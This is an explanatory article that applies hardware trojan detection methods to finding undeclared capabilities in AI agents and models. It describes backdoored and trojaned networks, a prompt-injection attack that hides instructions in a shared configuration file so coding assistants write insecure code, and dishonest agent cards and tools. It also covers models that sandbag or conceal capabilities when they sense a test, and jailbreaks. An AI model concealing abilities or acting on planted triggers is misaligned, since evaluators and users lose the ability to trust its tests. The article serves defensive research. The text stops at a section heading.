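# Detecting undeclared capabilities in AI agents with methods from hardware trojan detection

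## Hidden logic in chips and hidden abilities in AI models

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture, intended to go unnoticed until it acts. The altered chip passes its tests, but when a rare condition occurs in use, the extra logic activates and might leak an encryption key or halt the processor. Engineers have been developing ways to find such changes since the 2000s. Detection is hard because a modern chip has far too many possible states for engineers to test them all, and the attacker probably knew how the chip would be tested.

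People who build and test AI systems face a similar problem. An AI model may have an undeclared capability, meaning something it can do that neither its developer's description nor its test results show. An attacker may have put it there, or nobody may have thought to try the input that triggers it. Chip engineers' methods may therefore help, but how well each one works on AI models depends on the assumptions about chips it relies on.

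### How a chip reaches its customer

A chip begins as a written specification. Engineers at the company that owns the design turn it into code in a hardware description language, a programming language for circuits. Software translates that code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires that join them. More software then places the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout, a geometric plan of every transistor. A foundry (a chip factory) manufactures the chips from the layout. Other firms then package the chips, mount them on circuit boards, build them into products and sell the products.

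Few companies do all of this themselves, because a foundry costs so much to build and run. As a result, according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), an untrustworthy foundry, a single rogue process engineer, or someone who intercepts the layout files in transit could insert or alter logic, and the change would be hard to find afterwards. Designers also buy ready-made blocks of circuitry from outside vendors. Repairers and refurbishers handle chips later, but *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) associates that stage with changes to firmware, the software stored on the device, and identifies design and manufacturing as the more likely stages for inserting a hardware trojan.

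Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023) scored these opportunities for attack by effort and impact in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency. The effort score starts from how much reverse engineering the attacker must do, from 1 for someone with the source code to 5 for someone with only a finished device. They halve this score where the attacker works outside the owner's control. The impact score runs from 1 to 4 and is highest where the attacker works unsupervised and can also change the design directly.

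| Attacker | What the attacker works on | Example | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor of a block that the design owner buys | Source code of the block | Hides a trojan in the block | 1 | 1 |
| Design owner's employee | Source code | Adds a trojan by hand | 1 | 2 |
| Outside design house | Source code | Adds a trojan by hand | 0.5 | 4 |
| Foundry employee | Layout | Alters the layout | 1.5 | 4 |
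| Assembly worker | Finished chip | Adds an antenna to the package | 2 | 2 |
| Equipment manufacturer's employee | Finished device | Swaps in an infected device | 2.5 | 2 |

These numbers are based on judgement, not measurement, and the difference between 1.5 and 2 matters little. The ranking is still plausible, because an outside design house has readable source code and works unsupervised. Sisejkovic and colleagues also think that a serious attack might well need accomplices: an insider who reveals what the chip is for, a design house that builds in a trojan with a radio trigger, and an assembler who mounts the antenna.

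Researchers differ on which parties to trust. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* (2010), trust the big commercial makers of design software, and trust the final testing if the customer does it in its own test centre. The German study counts design software among the threats. Jain, Zhou and Guin, in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2021), point out that foundries commonly run the production tests, so a malicious foundry can read the test patterns in advance and design a trojan that none of them will set off.

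It is unclear how often any of this happens. As of January 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed hardware trojan outside the laboratory, though they also doubted that a company that found an infected chip would say so. The best-known allegation, that a trojan kept a Syrian radar system from warning of an airstrike, is speculation. A case from October 2026 comes closer. Ledger makes small devices that protect the keys to cryptocurrency holdings. According to Zetter (2026), in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*, thieves stole about $102 million through implants in Ledger devices that an authorised reseller had sold in Southeast Asia. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Ledger Confirms Hardware Wallet Tampering Amid $86M Crypto Theft Reports* that the implants could get past the devices' authenticity checks. An implant in a device differs from altered logic inside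 a chip and is easier to see once somebody opens the case, but these customers had no reason to open it because they had bought from a legitimate seller.

### A trigger, a payload and a test that misses both

Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, in *MERO* (2009), give an example small enough to follow by hand. Somewhere inside a circuit run three wires, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a fourth, *S*, whose value matters to the output. The attacker adds logic that corrupts *S* whenever *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1. One way to build it takes two steps:

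T = (NOT a) AND b AND c

S\* = S XOR T

T is 1 only for that one combination out of eight. When T is 0, the new wire S\* carries the same value as *S*, and when T is 1, it carries the opposite value. The condition on *a*, *b* and *c* is the trigger, and the corruption of *S* is the payload.

A sensible attacker picks wires that rarely take the required values. Suppose each of the three conditions holds on one clock cycle in a thousand, independently of the others. All three then hold together once in a billion cycles. A test of 100,000 random patterns has about one chance in 10,000 of triggering the combination, but it would occur roughly every ten seconds in a chip running at 100 million cycles a second on similarly varied inputs.

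Manufacturing tests use inputs chosen to find defects, and they do this very well. The classic defect is a "stuck-at" fault, a wire that stays at 0 or 1 whatever the circuit does. For each wire in the netlist, test software searches for an input that would make such a fault visible at an output. Engineers then report fault coverage, the share of listed faults that their test patterns would reveal. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar explain that even 100% coverage doesn't guarantee that a chip is free of trojans, because the software works from the netlist of the clean design, which doesn't include the attacker's gates. In the example, the patterns can confirm that *a*, *b* and *c* each switch properly without ever producing 0, 1 and 1 together. Even if that combination comes up by chance, the wrong value at *S* still has to travel through the rest of the circuit to an output that the testers are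 observing.

Engineers also cannot add every possible trojan to the fault list, because there are too many. For a standard benchmark circuit with only 451 gates, Chakraborty and colleagues counted about a billion possible triggers and about 100 billion distinct trojans, even with each trojan limited to at most four trigger wires and a single payload.

The trojan above is combinational: its trigger depends only on the values present at one moment. A sequential trojan has memory, so its trigger can depend on events over time. In the second example from Chakraborty and colleagues, a three-bit counter goes up by one each time the clock ticks while *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and *S* goes wrong only when the counter reaches a chosen number. A tester who produces the condition once, or even five times, may see no error. Jain and colleagues distinguish this from a second design, in which the condition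 needs to occur only once, and the counter then advances on every clock cycle. Analogue versions use a tiny capacitor instead, which gathers charge as a neighbouring wire switches back and forth, until the voltage crosses a threshold.

Payloads vary as much as triggers. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe the Illinois Malicious Processor, an experimental chip design by King and colleagues. Its modifications let an intruder log in with full administrator rights and no password, and each one enlarged the processor's logic by less than 1%. A processor like this has undeclared functions in addition to all those listed in its data sheet.

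### Models, agents and evaluations

A neural network has no gates that anyone chose one by one. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, explain the principle with a network of two inputs, two intermediate "neurons" and one output:

h₁ = φ(w₁₁x₁ + w₂₁x₂)

h₂ = φ(w₁₂x₁ + w₂₂x₂)

o = φ(wₒ₁h₁ + wₒ₂h₂)

The *x* values are the input and the *w* values are the weights, which set how strongly one neuron influences the next. The function φ transforms each sum before passing it on. The intermediate results h₁ and h₂ are activations, which change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Training starts from some set of weights and repeatedly measures the error E between the network's outputs and the correct ones. After each measurement, it moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, w ← w − α∇E, where the step size α is the learning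 rate. Nobody specifies what the network should do on inputs outside the training data, so its output there is whatever the weights happen to produce.

Large language models apply the same principle to text, with billions of weights. Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of a huge body of writing. They then fine-tune it, continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it follows instructions or refuses certain requests. Customers can often fine-tune the model again for their own purposes.

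An AI agent is such a model together with software that lets it act. The software supplies standing instructions, a memory and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model produces text that requests an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues from there. An agent's abilities therefore depend on this software as well as the model's weights. For example, the same model may be unable to multiply two long numbers reliably on its own but able to do so with a calculator. Without a memory, a model resembles a combinational circuit, in that its output depends only on its current input and sometimes on a random draw. Once an agent keeps notes from one session to the next, a hidden function could depend on events in earlier sessions, much as in a sequential trojan.

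Models, like chips, have a supply chain, which Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. The report closes a research programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced in 2019 to find hidden functions in trained models. Developers collect training data from websites they do not control, and an attacker can buy an expired web domain that still serves part of a well-known dataset. Many organisations download a finished model from a public repository and have never seen its training data. Attackers can also exploit fine-tuning and the platforms that host models for several customers. Earlier attacks made a model mislabel a picture, but attacks on agents can cause actions on a real computer, and they need not change the model's weights. In one attack on coding assistants, the attacker hides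 instructions as invisible characters in a shared configuration file, and the assistant then writes insecure code for everyone who uses the file.

Reese and colleagues had not seen real attackers use hidden triggers. People have uploaded models that run malicious code when loaded, but those attacks don't involve a trigger in the weights. The programme's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack, though the detectors could have missed one. Research on AI models, like research on chips, gets nearly all of its evidence from specimens that researchers built themselves, and a method that finds those may not find what a determined attacker would build.

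A capability evaluation is AI's closest equivalent to a chip maker's test bench. The evaluator gives a model or agent a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or simulated network break-ins, and scores the results. The score holds for the prompts, tools and number of attempts that the evaluator allowed. A success proves that the agent can do the task under those conditions, but a failure proves much less, because the agent may lack the ability, the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way, or the input may have lacked a trigger the evaluator didn't know about.

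### Where the two fields met

Liu, Xie and Srivastava came to neural networks from chip security. In their scenario, a company buys a trained network from a vendor, just as it would buy a block of circuitry. Their example is a face recognition module for a locked building, which the vendor has trained to accept a spy's face as that of an authorised person. The module works correctly when the buyer tests it with the faces it is supposed to know. They called such hidden functions neural Trojans, citing Tehranipoor and Koushanfar's survey of hardware Trojans.

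The experiment trained a small network to read handwritten digits, using 60,000 ordinary images plus 864 images of the digit 4 printed in computer fonts, which served as the trigger. Ten versions of the network each learned to give the printed 4s a different label, from 0 to 9, and an eleventh had no trojan. On new printed 4s, the trojan versions gave the attacker's chosen label 99.2% of the time. On ordinary handwritten digits, they were right 97.77% of the time, against 97.97% for the clean network. That is a difference of about twenty images in 10,000, too small for a buyer to notice. The test was an easy case for the attacker, though. A buyer who thought of trying printed digits would have found the trojan within minutes, and one of the ten versions was trained to label printed 4s as 4, which is the correct label.

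The same paper tested three defences. A filter for unfamiliar inputs caught 99.8% of the triggers but also rejected 12.2% of legitimate images. Further training on 12,000 clean examples cut the trojan's success rate to 5.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points. The third defence passed every image through a second network that could reproduce only handwritten digits well, and the resulting distortion disabled 90.2% of the triggers. All three make the trojan less dangerous in use, but a buyer cannot tell from any of them whether the network contained one.

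Liu and colleagues thought parts of hardware trojan detection would not carry over to neural networks, for two reasons. First, a digital circuit has a right answer for every input, so a single wrong output is evidence of a problem, whereas neural networks routinely make mistakes and one more indicates nothing in particular. Second, the buyer of a network has no trusted copy to compare it with, because a buyer who could train a clean one would not have needed the vendor.

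People and ideas continued to move between the fields. Koushanfar, co-author of the 2010 survey, worked on one of the teams in the IARPA programme. Luong Nguyen came to the comparison through work on measurement. In *Creating a backscattering side channel to enable detection of dormant hardware trojans*, Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) probed chips with an external electromagnetic signal that could reveal a structural difference even if the trojan never activated. In a later commentary on that work, Nguyen likens it to research that looks inside neural networks, for instance by training simple classifiers on their activations. Nguyen argues that in both cases behavioural tests cannot rule out a dormant function, so testers must also examine the structure. The commentary reports no experiment, and its analogy is loose at one point. Chip engineers need ingenious instruments to observe the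 inside of a working chip, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can read every activation exactly but has difficulty interpreting the values.

Chip engineers use three main families of methods to detect trojans. Logic testing looks for inputs that may set off a trojan's trigger by driving rare nodes (points in a circuit that seldom take one of their two values) into their rare states. Side-channel analysis measures by-products of the chip's operation, such as power use and delay, which extra gates may alter even if the trojan never fully activates. Comparison checks the suspect chip against a golden reference, a chip or design that engineers trust to be clean. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) notes that detection often requires a golden reference, and many side-channel measurements also need one. Whether these methods can find an undeclared capability in an AI agent depends on whether the agent has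 equivalents of what they rely on: internal states that a tester can list and force, a by-product that the hidden function always leaves, and a version of the system that somebody has good reason to trust.

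## What makes a capability undeclared

Logic in a chip is a deviation if the chip's written specification doesn't call for it, whatever the logic does. It may be very hard to find, but once someone finds it, nobody needs to argue about whether it belongs there. An AI agent has no comparable specification. Its developer may publish several descriptions of it, but all of them leave out most of what it can do.

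### What developers have to declare

The fullest description of a large model is usually its system card, in which the developer describes the model and reports safety test results. It covers the abilities the developer thought to test.

European Union rules set a minimum for some of what developers declare about their models. Developers can meet the AI Act's requirements by following a voluntary Code of Practice, and the European Commission can enforce the requirements from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The news site The Decoder reports that developers who follow the Code fill in a form about the model's architecture, training methods, data sources and energy use. Developers of the most advanced models also write a Model Report, which must describe how they intend the model to behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model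 Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* lists what belongs in that description, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse to help. These items cover how the developer built the model and wants it to behave, but they do not include a list of its abilities.

The Code is more specific about risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that these developers must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model that is much better at cyberattacks than its developer reported clearly deviates from that report. Outside such areas, nobody can conclude that a model lacks an ability just because its developer didn't mention it.

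Agents also come with descriptions for other agents to read. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs, an organisation describes its agent in an "agent card", a small file on its website. Another organisation's agent reads the card and decides, without human review, whether to hand over a task. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists 14 fields in version 1.0 of the card. Eight are compulsory: name, description, version, interfaces, capabilities, default input formats, default output formats and skills. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference for the protocol, defines a skill as "largely a descriptive concept" for behaviours at which the agent is likely to succeed. The provider doesn't have to list anything else the agent can do.

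The protocol doesn't require anyone to check the skills either. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analysed the protocol's rules assuming that everyone obeys them and uses every optional safeguard. Even then, a dishonest provider could advertise false skills, receive confidential data along with a task, and return made-up results without causing a protocol error. Providers can sign their cards cryptographically, but a signature proves only who published the card and that nobody has altered it since.

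Cards are still rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310. They also built a filter that uses a language model to judge each card. With the best model, it caught 97.0% of the manipulations they had inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless ones. On a separate set of synthetic cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the manipulations. Because the filter examines only the card, it can flag a weather assistant whose card offers cryptocurrency transactions, but not one that can make such transactions and doesn't list them on its card.

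A single tool's description comes closer to a chip specification, because there is program code to compare it with. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the model chooses among them by reading a short description of each. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, write Φ_claim for the functions in a tool's description and Φ_act for the functions that its code performs. The tool has undeclared functionality when

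Φ_claim ⊂ Φ_act

that is, when the code does everything in the description and something more. In their example, a tool for searching local files also searches cloud storage.

Shi and colleagues used an automated checker to examine 19,200 tools and found mismatches between description and code in 1,907 of them (9.93%). Another 2,170 had no description. The most common fault, at 35.4% of mismatches, was a description that listed functions missing from the code. But one tool described as only echoing a message also returned a secret key from the computer it ran on. Many mismatches probably arose without an attacker, because the description was vague or nobody had updated it when the code changed.

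Agents can also load skill packages, which are bundles of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a mismatch between description and contents in 319 of 633 packages. The sample combined 133 packages from a collection made for research on attacks with the 500 most downloaded packages on a public site. At least 186 of the public packages had mismatches, even if all 133 of the others did. Meng and colleagues count a function as undeclared only if using the package can trigger it and its effect reaches the agent or the outside world. When they can't complete the comparison, they record the result as "unknown" instead of passing the package, which would be a good rule for testing agents too.

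An agent's skill packages can also change after release. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that nine could load skill packages. One, Hermes, writes new packages from tasks it has completed. A description of such an agent can go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A list of topics on which a model should refuse to help describes the model's behaviour, not what it can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do.

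Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make this precise with a model from educational testing. Let θ be a system's level of some capability and *b* the difficulty of a task. The probability of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and *a* sets how sharply success rises as θ passes *b*. More capability always helps. With a propensity, such as caution, too much can do as much harm as too little, so a task has a lower limit *b*₁ and an upper limit *b*₂. In simplified form,

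P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

where θ is now the strength of the tendency and A scales the peak of the curve to 1. If a task has no upper limit, the formula turns back into the first one.

Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. An overcautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, although both may be able to do the arithmetic. In experiments on six families of models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

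A model can score low on a test because it lacks the capability or because it has the capability but doesn't show it. For example, a model that refuses to write malware scores zero whether or not it could write some. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. A capability is undeclared if the model has it but has not successfully shown it in any test the developer reported.

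A capability may be undeclared only because the tests haven't brought it out. If nobody is hiding it, it is latent. It is concealed if the model, or whoever trained it, keeps it from showing. A model that sandbags, performing below its real ability in an evaluation, is concealing a capability. Researchers imitate this with password-locked models, which they train to perform badly unless the input contains a password. Latent and concealed capabilities can produce the same test scores, but they differ in what happens when the tester tries harder. A better prompt may be enough to bring out a latent capability, while a model that is concealing one may conceal it again.

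### Capability under which conditions

"Can do" also needs a limit, because what a model can do depends on the help it gets. Let E be the set of conditions a tester allows: certain prompts, tools, numbers of attempts and amounts of further training. The capabilities of a system M are then

C(M, E) = all tasks that M completes reliably under at least one condition in E

Adding conditions to E can only make C larger. If E includes unlimited further training, almost any large model could learn almost anything, so C would hardly distinguish M from other large models. At the other extreme, if E contains only the developer's own tests, C is the same as the test results and no capability is undeclared.

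A sensible E lies between these extremes and contains what the people who will have access to the agent can realistically supply. For a model behind a chat window, that means prompts and repeated attempts. For a model whose weights anyone can download, it includes fine-tuning as well. If E* stands for these realistic conditions and D for the capabilities that the developer's description and test results show, the undeclared capabilities are

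U = C(M, E*) − D

that is, whatever is in C and not in D.

The EU's Code treats conditions similarly. In one of the opening principles of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of that part of the Code, developers recognise that risk assessment should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, other software into which the model may be integrated, and the computing power available when it runs. Developers can also schedule lighter tests for when a model gains more computing power or new "affordances", roughly its tools and access.

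### Hard cases

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built a benchmark of backdoored models, point out that any ordinary model has a near-infinite number of backdoor-like behaviours. If a user puts "Respond Spanish:" before a text, the model answers in Spanish. The phrase works as a trigger and the change of language as a payload, so a search for short phrases with large effects might well find it. But it isn't an undeclared capability if the developer has declared that the model follows instructions and writes Spanish. Finding a trigger is therefore not enough to show that a capability is undeclared, and the behaviour must also be checked against D.

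In principle, a defender could investigate everything outside a complete declaration of an agent's capabilities. No developer publishes one, so in practice the defender has to choose particular harms to look for. Hughes and colleagues go further and conclude that a defender has to know what the attacker wanted to achieve, because otherwise a search produces too many false alarms, and a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. This slightly overstates the case, since they could easily tell that something was odd about their own backdoored models, though they regard those models as crude.

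When a customer connects a new tool to an agent, it can be unclear whether the tool counts as part of the agent. Suppose a company offers an agent for booking travel, and a customer connects it to a command line, which lets it find weak passwords on a network. If the company lets customers connect tools, this capability was latent, and the company tested the agent under too few conditions. But if the company blocks new tools, the agent gained the capability only when somebody changed the system. Testing each tool separately can also miss capabilities. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe "skill chaining", in which individually harmless skills allow more powerful actions in combination, so an accurate description of every part can still leave out something the whole agent can do.

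Sometimes a model fails at a task until its prompt includes one worked example, and then succeeds. To decide whether the example taught the ability or revealed it, a tester can compare what the example contains with what the model does afterwards. If a model translates thousands of sentences correctly after seeing one translated sentence, it must have learned the language during training, because one sentence contains only a few words of it. The ability was therefore latent. If the example instead contains the key to a private code, and the model uses it to read other messages, the example supplied the decisive information, and the model already had only a more general ability to apply a key. The distinction is harder to draw when the model is trained further on thousands of examples, because that many examples can teach a lot as well as reveal existing abilities.

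A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Usually the prompt contains far too little information to teach the task, so the model already had the capability and the prompt changed only its propensity to use it. The capability was undeclared if the developer had treated refusals as inability. If the developer had instead measured the capability with refusals switched off and published the result, the jailbreak exposes only a weak safeguard.

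Jailbreaks also look a lot like triggers, but nobody planted them and many different prompts can have the same effect. When Hughes and colleagues used a standard search method to look for triggers they had planted, they found generic jailbreaks instead.

### When the hidden part is in the chip

So far M has been a model with its tools, but hidden logic can also sit in the hardware that runs the model. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, put a hardware trojan into the design of a commercial accelerator, a chip that speeds up neural networks. The trojan replaces a few of the model's weights as they enter the chip. In the demonstration, a traffic-sign recognition system misclassified stop signs as right-of-way signs whenever a trigger pattern covered 6.25% of the image. The trojan replaced 30 weights, 0.069% of the total, and enlarged the circuit by 0.24% without slowing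 it down.

The model file outside the chip is unchanged, so a cryptographic check of the file finds nothing wrong. Comparing the chip with a trojan-free one might reveal the change, but Warnecke and colleagues assume that the chip's designer or a supplier inserted the trojan, so the buyer has no clean chip for comparison. The attack is difficult because the attacker must tamper with the chip before or during manufacture and later get access to a device in use to load the replacement weights.

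*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) split a backdoor between the model and the chip. It altered at most three neurons to produce unusually high values when an image contained the trigger. One added circuit detects those values, and another then changes the model's final answer. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) reported that the simplest version misclassified every triggered image on the altered chip. Without that chip, the same model misclassified fewer than 1% of the triggered images, and two tools for finding backdoored models detected nothing.

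The evidence that chip testing would also miss this backdoor is weaker. Amgain and colleagues argue that logic testing would face too many possible inputs and that the extra circuitry is too small to distinguish from normal manufacturing variation, but they didn't run either kind of test. The backdoor added at most about a tenth of a percent to the chip's area, but on one of the three chip designs, the version that used several neurons increased power use by a few percent. The experiments covered only image classifiers on specialised chips for small devices and excluded general-purpose processors such as GPUs. Swarup Bhunia, a co-author, told Help Net Security that the method should extend to language models on specialised chips, which the team was still working on. Bhunia thinks an effective defence would combine checks of the manufactured chip with monitoring of the model in use.

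M has to include everything between the input and the action: the weights, the surrounding software, the tools and the hardware. If M meant only the weights, neither system would have a hidden function, because neither set of weights produces the attacker's result on an ordinary chip.

### What the comparison with chips assumes

The comparison with hardware trojans makes four assumptions, each of which helps the tester. The first is that there is a specification, so the tester can recognise a deviation. The second is that the hidden part is separable from the rest, so it takes up space or power that someone can measure, and engineers could in principle remove it. The third is that the hidden part has a trigger, which the tester can search for. The fourth is that a person inserted the function, so there was probably an earlier version without it, which might serve as a golden reference.

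Even deliberate backdoors vary greatly in how separable the hidden part is. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys backdoors that attackers build into a network's structure (its layers and the connections between them) and compares them to a hidden gate in a chip. Some use a separate path that bypasses the normal computation. Others share layers with it, or leave and rejoin it several times, so that no single piece looks malicious.

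A backdoor built into a network's structure can also survive retraining. Childress and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers reset all of a network's weights and retrained it on clean data. A structural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, whereas one stored in the weights worked less than 2% of the time. Even a separate part can go unnoticed, however. In a related user study, only 37% of professional reviewers spotted an added piece of network.

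The table shows how far each assumption holds. "Partial" means the developer has declared some things clearly enough that a deviation can be recognized, as with the four risks in the EU's Code.

| What is undeclared | Specification | Separable hidden part | Trigger | Someone put it there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware trojan in a chip | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Extra function in a tool's code | Partial: a short description | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes, but often the description is just incomplete |
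| Backdoor in a network's structure | Partial, or yes if the buyer has the intended design | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoor trained into the weights | Partial | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoor split between model and chip | Yes for the chip, partial for the model | Yes in the chip, hardly in the model | Yes | Yes |
| Capability that a model conceals by itself | Partial | Unknown | Probably: signs that it is or isn't in a test | Not necessarily |
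| Latent capability, including one that a jailbreak or new tool brings out | Partial | No known one | No single one | No |

Latent capabilities are probably the most common kind of undeclared capability, and they fit the comparison with hardware trojans worst. A model may acquire one in the same training that gave it its declared abilities, and use many of the same weights for both. In that case, no earlier version of the model has all the declared abilities and lacks only the undeclared one. A tester can still look for conditions that bring the capability out, but has no reason to expect that it depends on one rare input.

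## Forcing rare internal states in chips

An attacker who wants to hide a trojan will probably build its trigger from rare nodes, but a tester with the netlist can find those nodes too. The tester can then choose inputs that drive them into their rare states and see whether anything goes wrong.

Trying every input is hopeless. A circuit with only 64 inputs has about 18 billion billion input patterns, and a tester who applied 100 million of them a second would need more than 5,000 years. Concentrating on rare nodes shrinks the problem, but still leaves too many possible triggers to test one at a time. Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022), in *DETERRENT*, give the example of a circuit with 150 rare nodes and a trigger that uses four of them. The tester doesn't know which four, and the number of ways to choose them is

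(150 · 149 · 148 · 147) / (4 · 3 · 2 · 1) ≈ 20 million

A chip with 1,000 rare nodes has about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ possible eight-node triggers, according to Lyu and Mishra (2021) in *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*.

One input pattern sets every node in the circuit at once. If it gives 50 rare nodes their rare values together, it activates all 230,300 four-node triggers that an attacker could build from them, but such patterns are hard to find.

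### Activating every rare node many times

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a simple way to find them in 2009. MERO, short for "multiple excitation of rare occurrence", works from the netlist of the trojan-free design:

1. Simulate the circuit on 100,000 random input patterns and count how often each node is 0 and how often it is 1. A node is rare if it takes one of its values no more often than a chosen threshold, which was 20% in the main experiments.
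2. Sort the random patterns by how many rare nodes each one drives to their rare values, and start with the best.
3. Flip the first bit of that pattern. If more rare nodes now take their rare values, keep the change, and otherwise undo it. Do the same for every other bit, ignoring nodes that have already taken their rare values N times.
4. Add the altered pattern to the test set if it brings at least one rare node closer to N.
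5. Go on to the next pattern, and stop when every rare node has taken its rare value at least N times or the random patterns run out.

MERO relies on the idea that if each rare node takes its rare value often enough, the nodes in the attacker's trigger will sometimes do so at the same time. It therefore doesn't target any particular trigger.

How often is "often enough"? Suppose the tester applies T patterns, and a node takes its rare value with probability p₁. The expected number of times is T · p₁, which must be at least N, so

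T = c · N / p₁

where c is 1 or more and depends on the test set. If all q nodes of a trigger take their rare values together with probability p_joint, the expected number of activations is

S = T · p_joint = c · N · p_joint / p₁

If the nodes are independent, p_joint is the product p₁ · p₂ · … · p_q. The p₁ cancels, leaving

S = c · N · (p₂ · p₃ · … · p_q)

With N = 1,000, c = 1 and a probability of 0.05 for every node, a two-node trigger gives S = 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 expected activations. A four-node trigger gives S = 1,000 × 0.05³ = 0.125, so the chance of activating it at least once is about 12%. To expect one activation, the tester would have to raise N to 8,000, and each additional node would multiply the required N by 20.

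The formula shows the trend better than it predicts results. Nodes in a real circuit share inputs, so their values aren't independent, and MERO is designed to favour patterns that activate many rare nodes at once. The experiments also used a generous threshold. If all four nodes take their rare values 20% of the time, S is 8.

### Triggered but not detected

Chakraborty and colleagues tested MERO in simulation on eight standard benchmark circuits of about 1,000 to 6,500 nodes each. They sampled up to 100,000 random trojans per circuit, discarded those whose triggers no input could activate, and set N to 1,000. The table gives the average percentage of trojans that each set of patterns triggered and the percentage it detected.

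| Test patterns | Two-node triggers: triggered | Two-node triggers: detected | Four-node triggers: triggered | Four-node triggers: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing tests for stuck-at faults | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random patterns | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

MERO needed about 14,500 patterns on average, 85% fewer than the random set. Its advantage in coverage was smaller, and the random patterns triggered more of the four-node trojans than MERO did on two of the eight circuits.

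Even with MERO, roughly one in nine of the four-node trojans that the tests triggered went undetected. On one circuit, the tests triggered 99.1% of the four-node trojans but detected only 78.8%. A triggered trojan can go undetected because the error it causes can disappear before it reaches an output. For example, if the corrupted wire leads to an AND gate whose other input is 0, the gate produces 0 whatever the wire's value.

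MERO chooses test patterns only to activate rare nodes, so it does nothing to carry a resulting error to an output. Chakraborty and colleagues tried two remedies on a small circuit. When deciding whether to keep a flipped bit, they counted the nodes whose values were visible at an output as well as the rare nodes activated, which improved detection by 6.5%. Adding five observation points to the circuit improved detection by about 4%, but only someone who can still change the design can do this.

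Counting triggers are harder to set off because the condition has to occur many times. In the formula, S has to reach the counter's threshold rather than 1. The experiments tested three circuits with counters that advanced whenever two rare nodes took their rare values together. With no counter, MERO triggered 98.6% of the trojans on average and detected 93.6%. With a 32-state counter, it triggered 92.6% and detected 87.7%, while random patterns triggered 82.3% and detected 78.2%. On the hardest of the three circuits, MERO triggered 79.8% of the 32-state trojans and random patterns triggered 48.6%.

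These counters never went backwards. An attacker could make a counter return to an earlier state when some other event occurs, and Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that coverage might then change. They suggest adjusting N, but didn't test that.

### Why MERO failed on a processor

Lyu and Mishra tested MERO under harder conditions. They used eight-node triggers, lowered the rarity threshold to 10% for the small circuits, and added two larger designs, a memory controller and a MIPS processor, with a threshold of 0.5%. For each design, they sampled 1,000 triggers that some input could activate. MERO took 76 hours to produce 25,042 patterns for the processor, which activated two of the 1,000 triggers. Its patterns for the memory controller activated none.

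The problem came partly from the larger designs and partly from triggers that were far rarer than in the original experiments. Eight independent nodes that each take their rare values 0.5% of the time do so together less than once in 10¹⁸ patterns.

MERO also often failed to reach its target. In most circuits, some of the rarest nodes almost never took their rare values, while easier ones took theirs many thousands of times. MERO flips one bit at a time and keeps only immediate improvements, so it probably cannot reach a state that needs several particular bits to change together. Even when it reached the target in one small circuit, with every rare node taking its rare value at least 1,000 times, it activated only 50.6% of the eight-node triggers.

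### Fitting many rare states into one pattern

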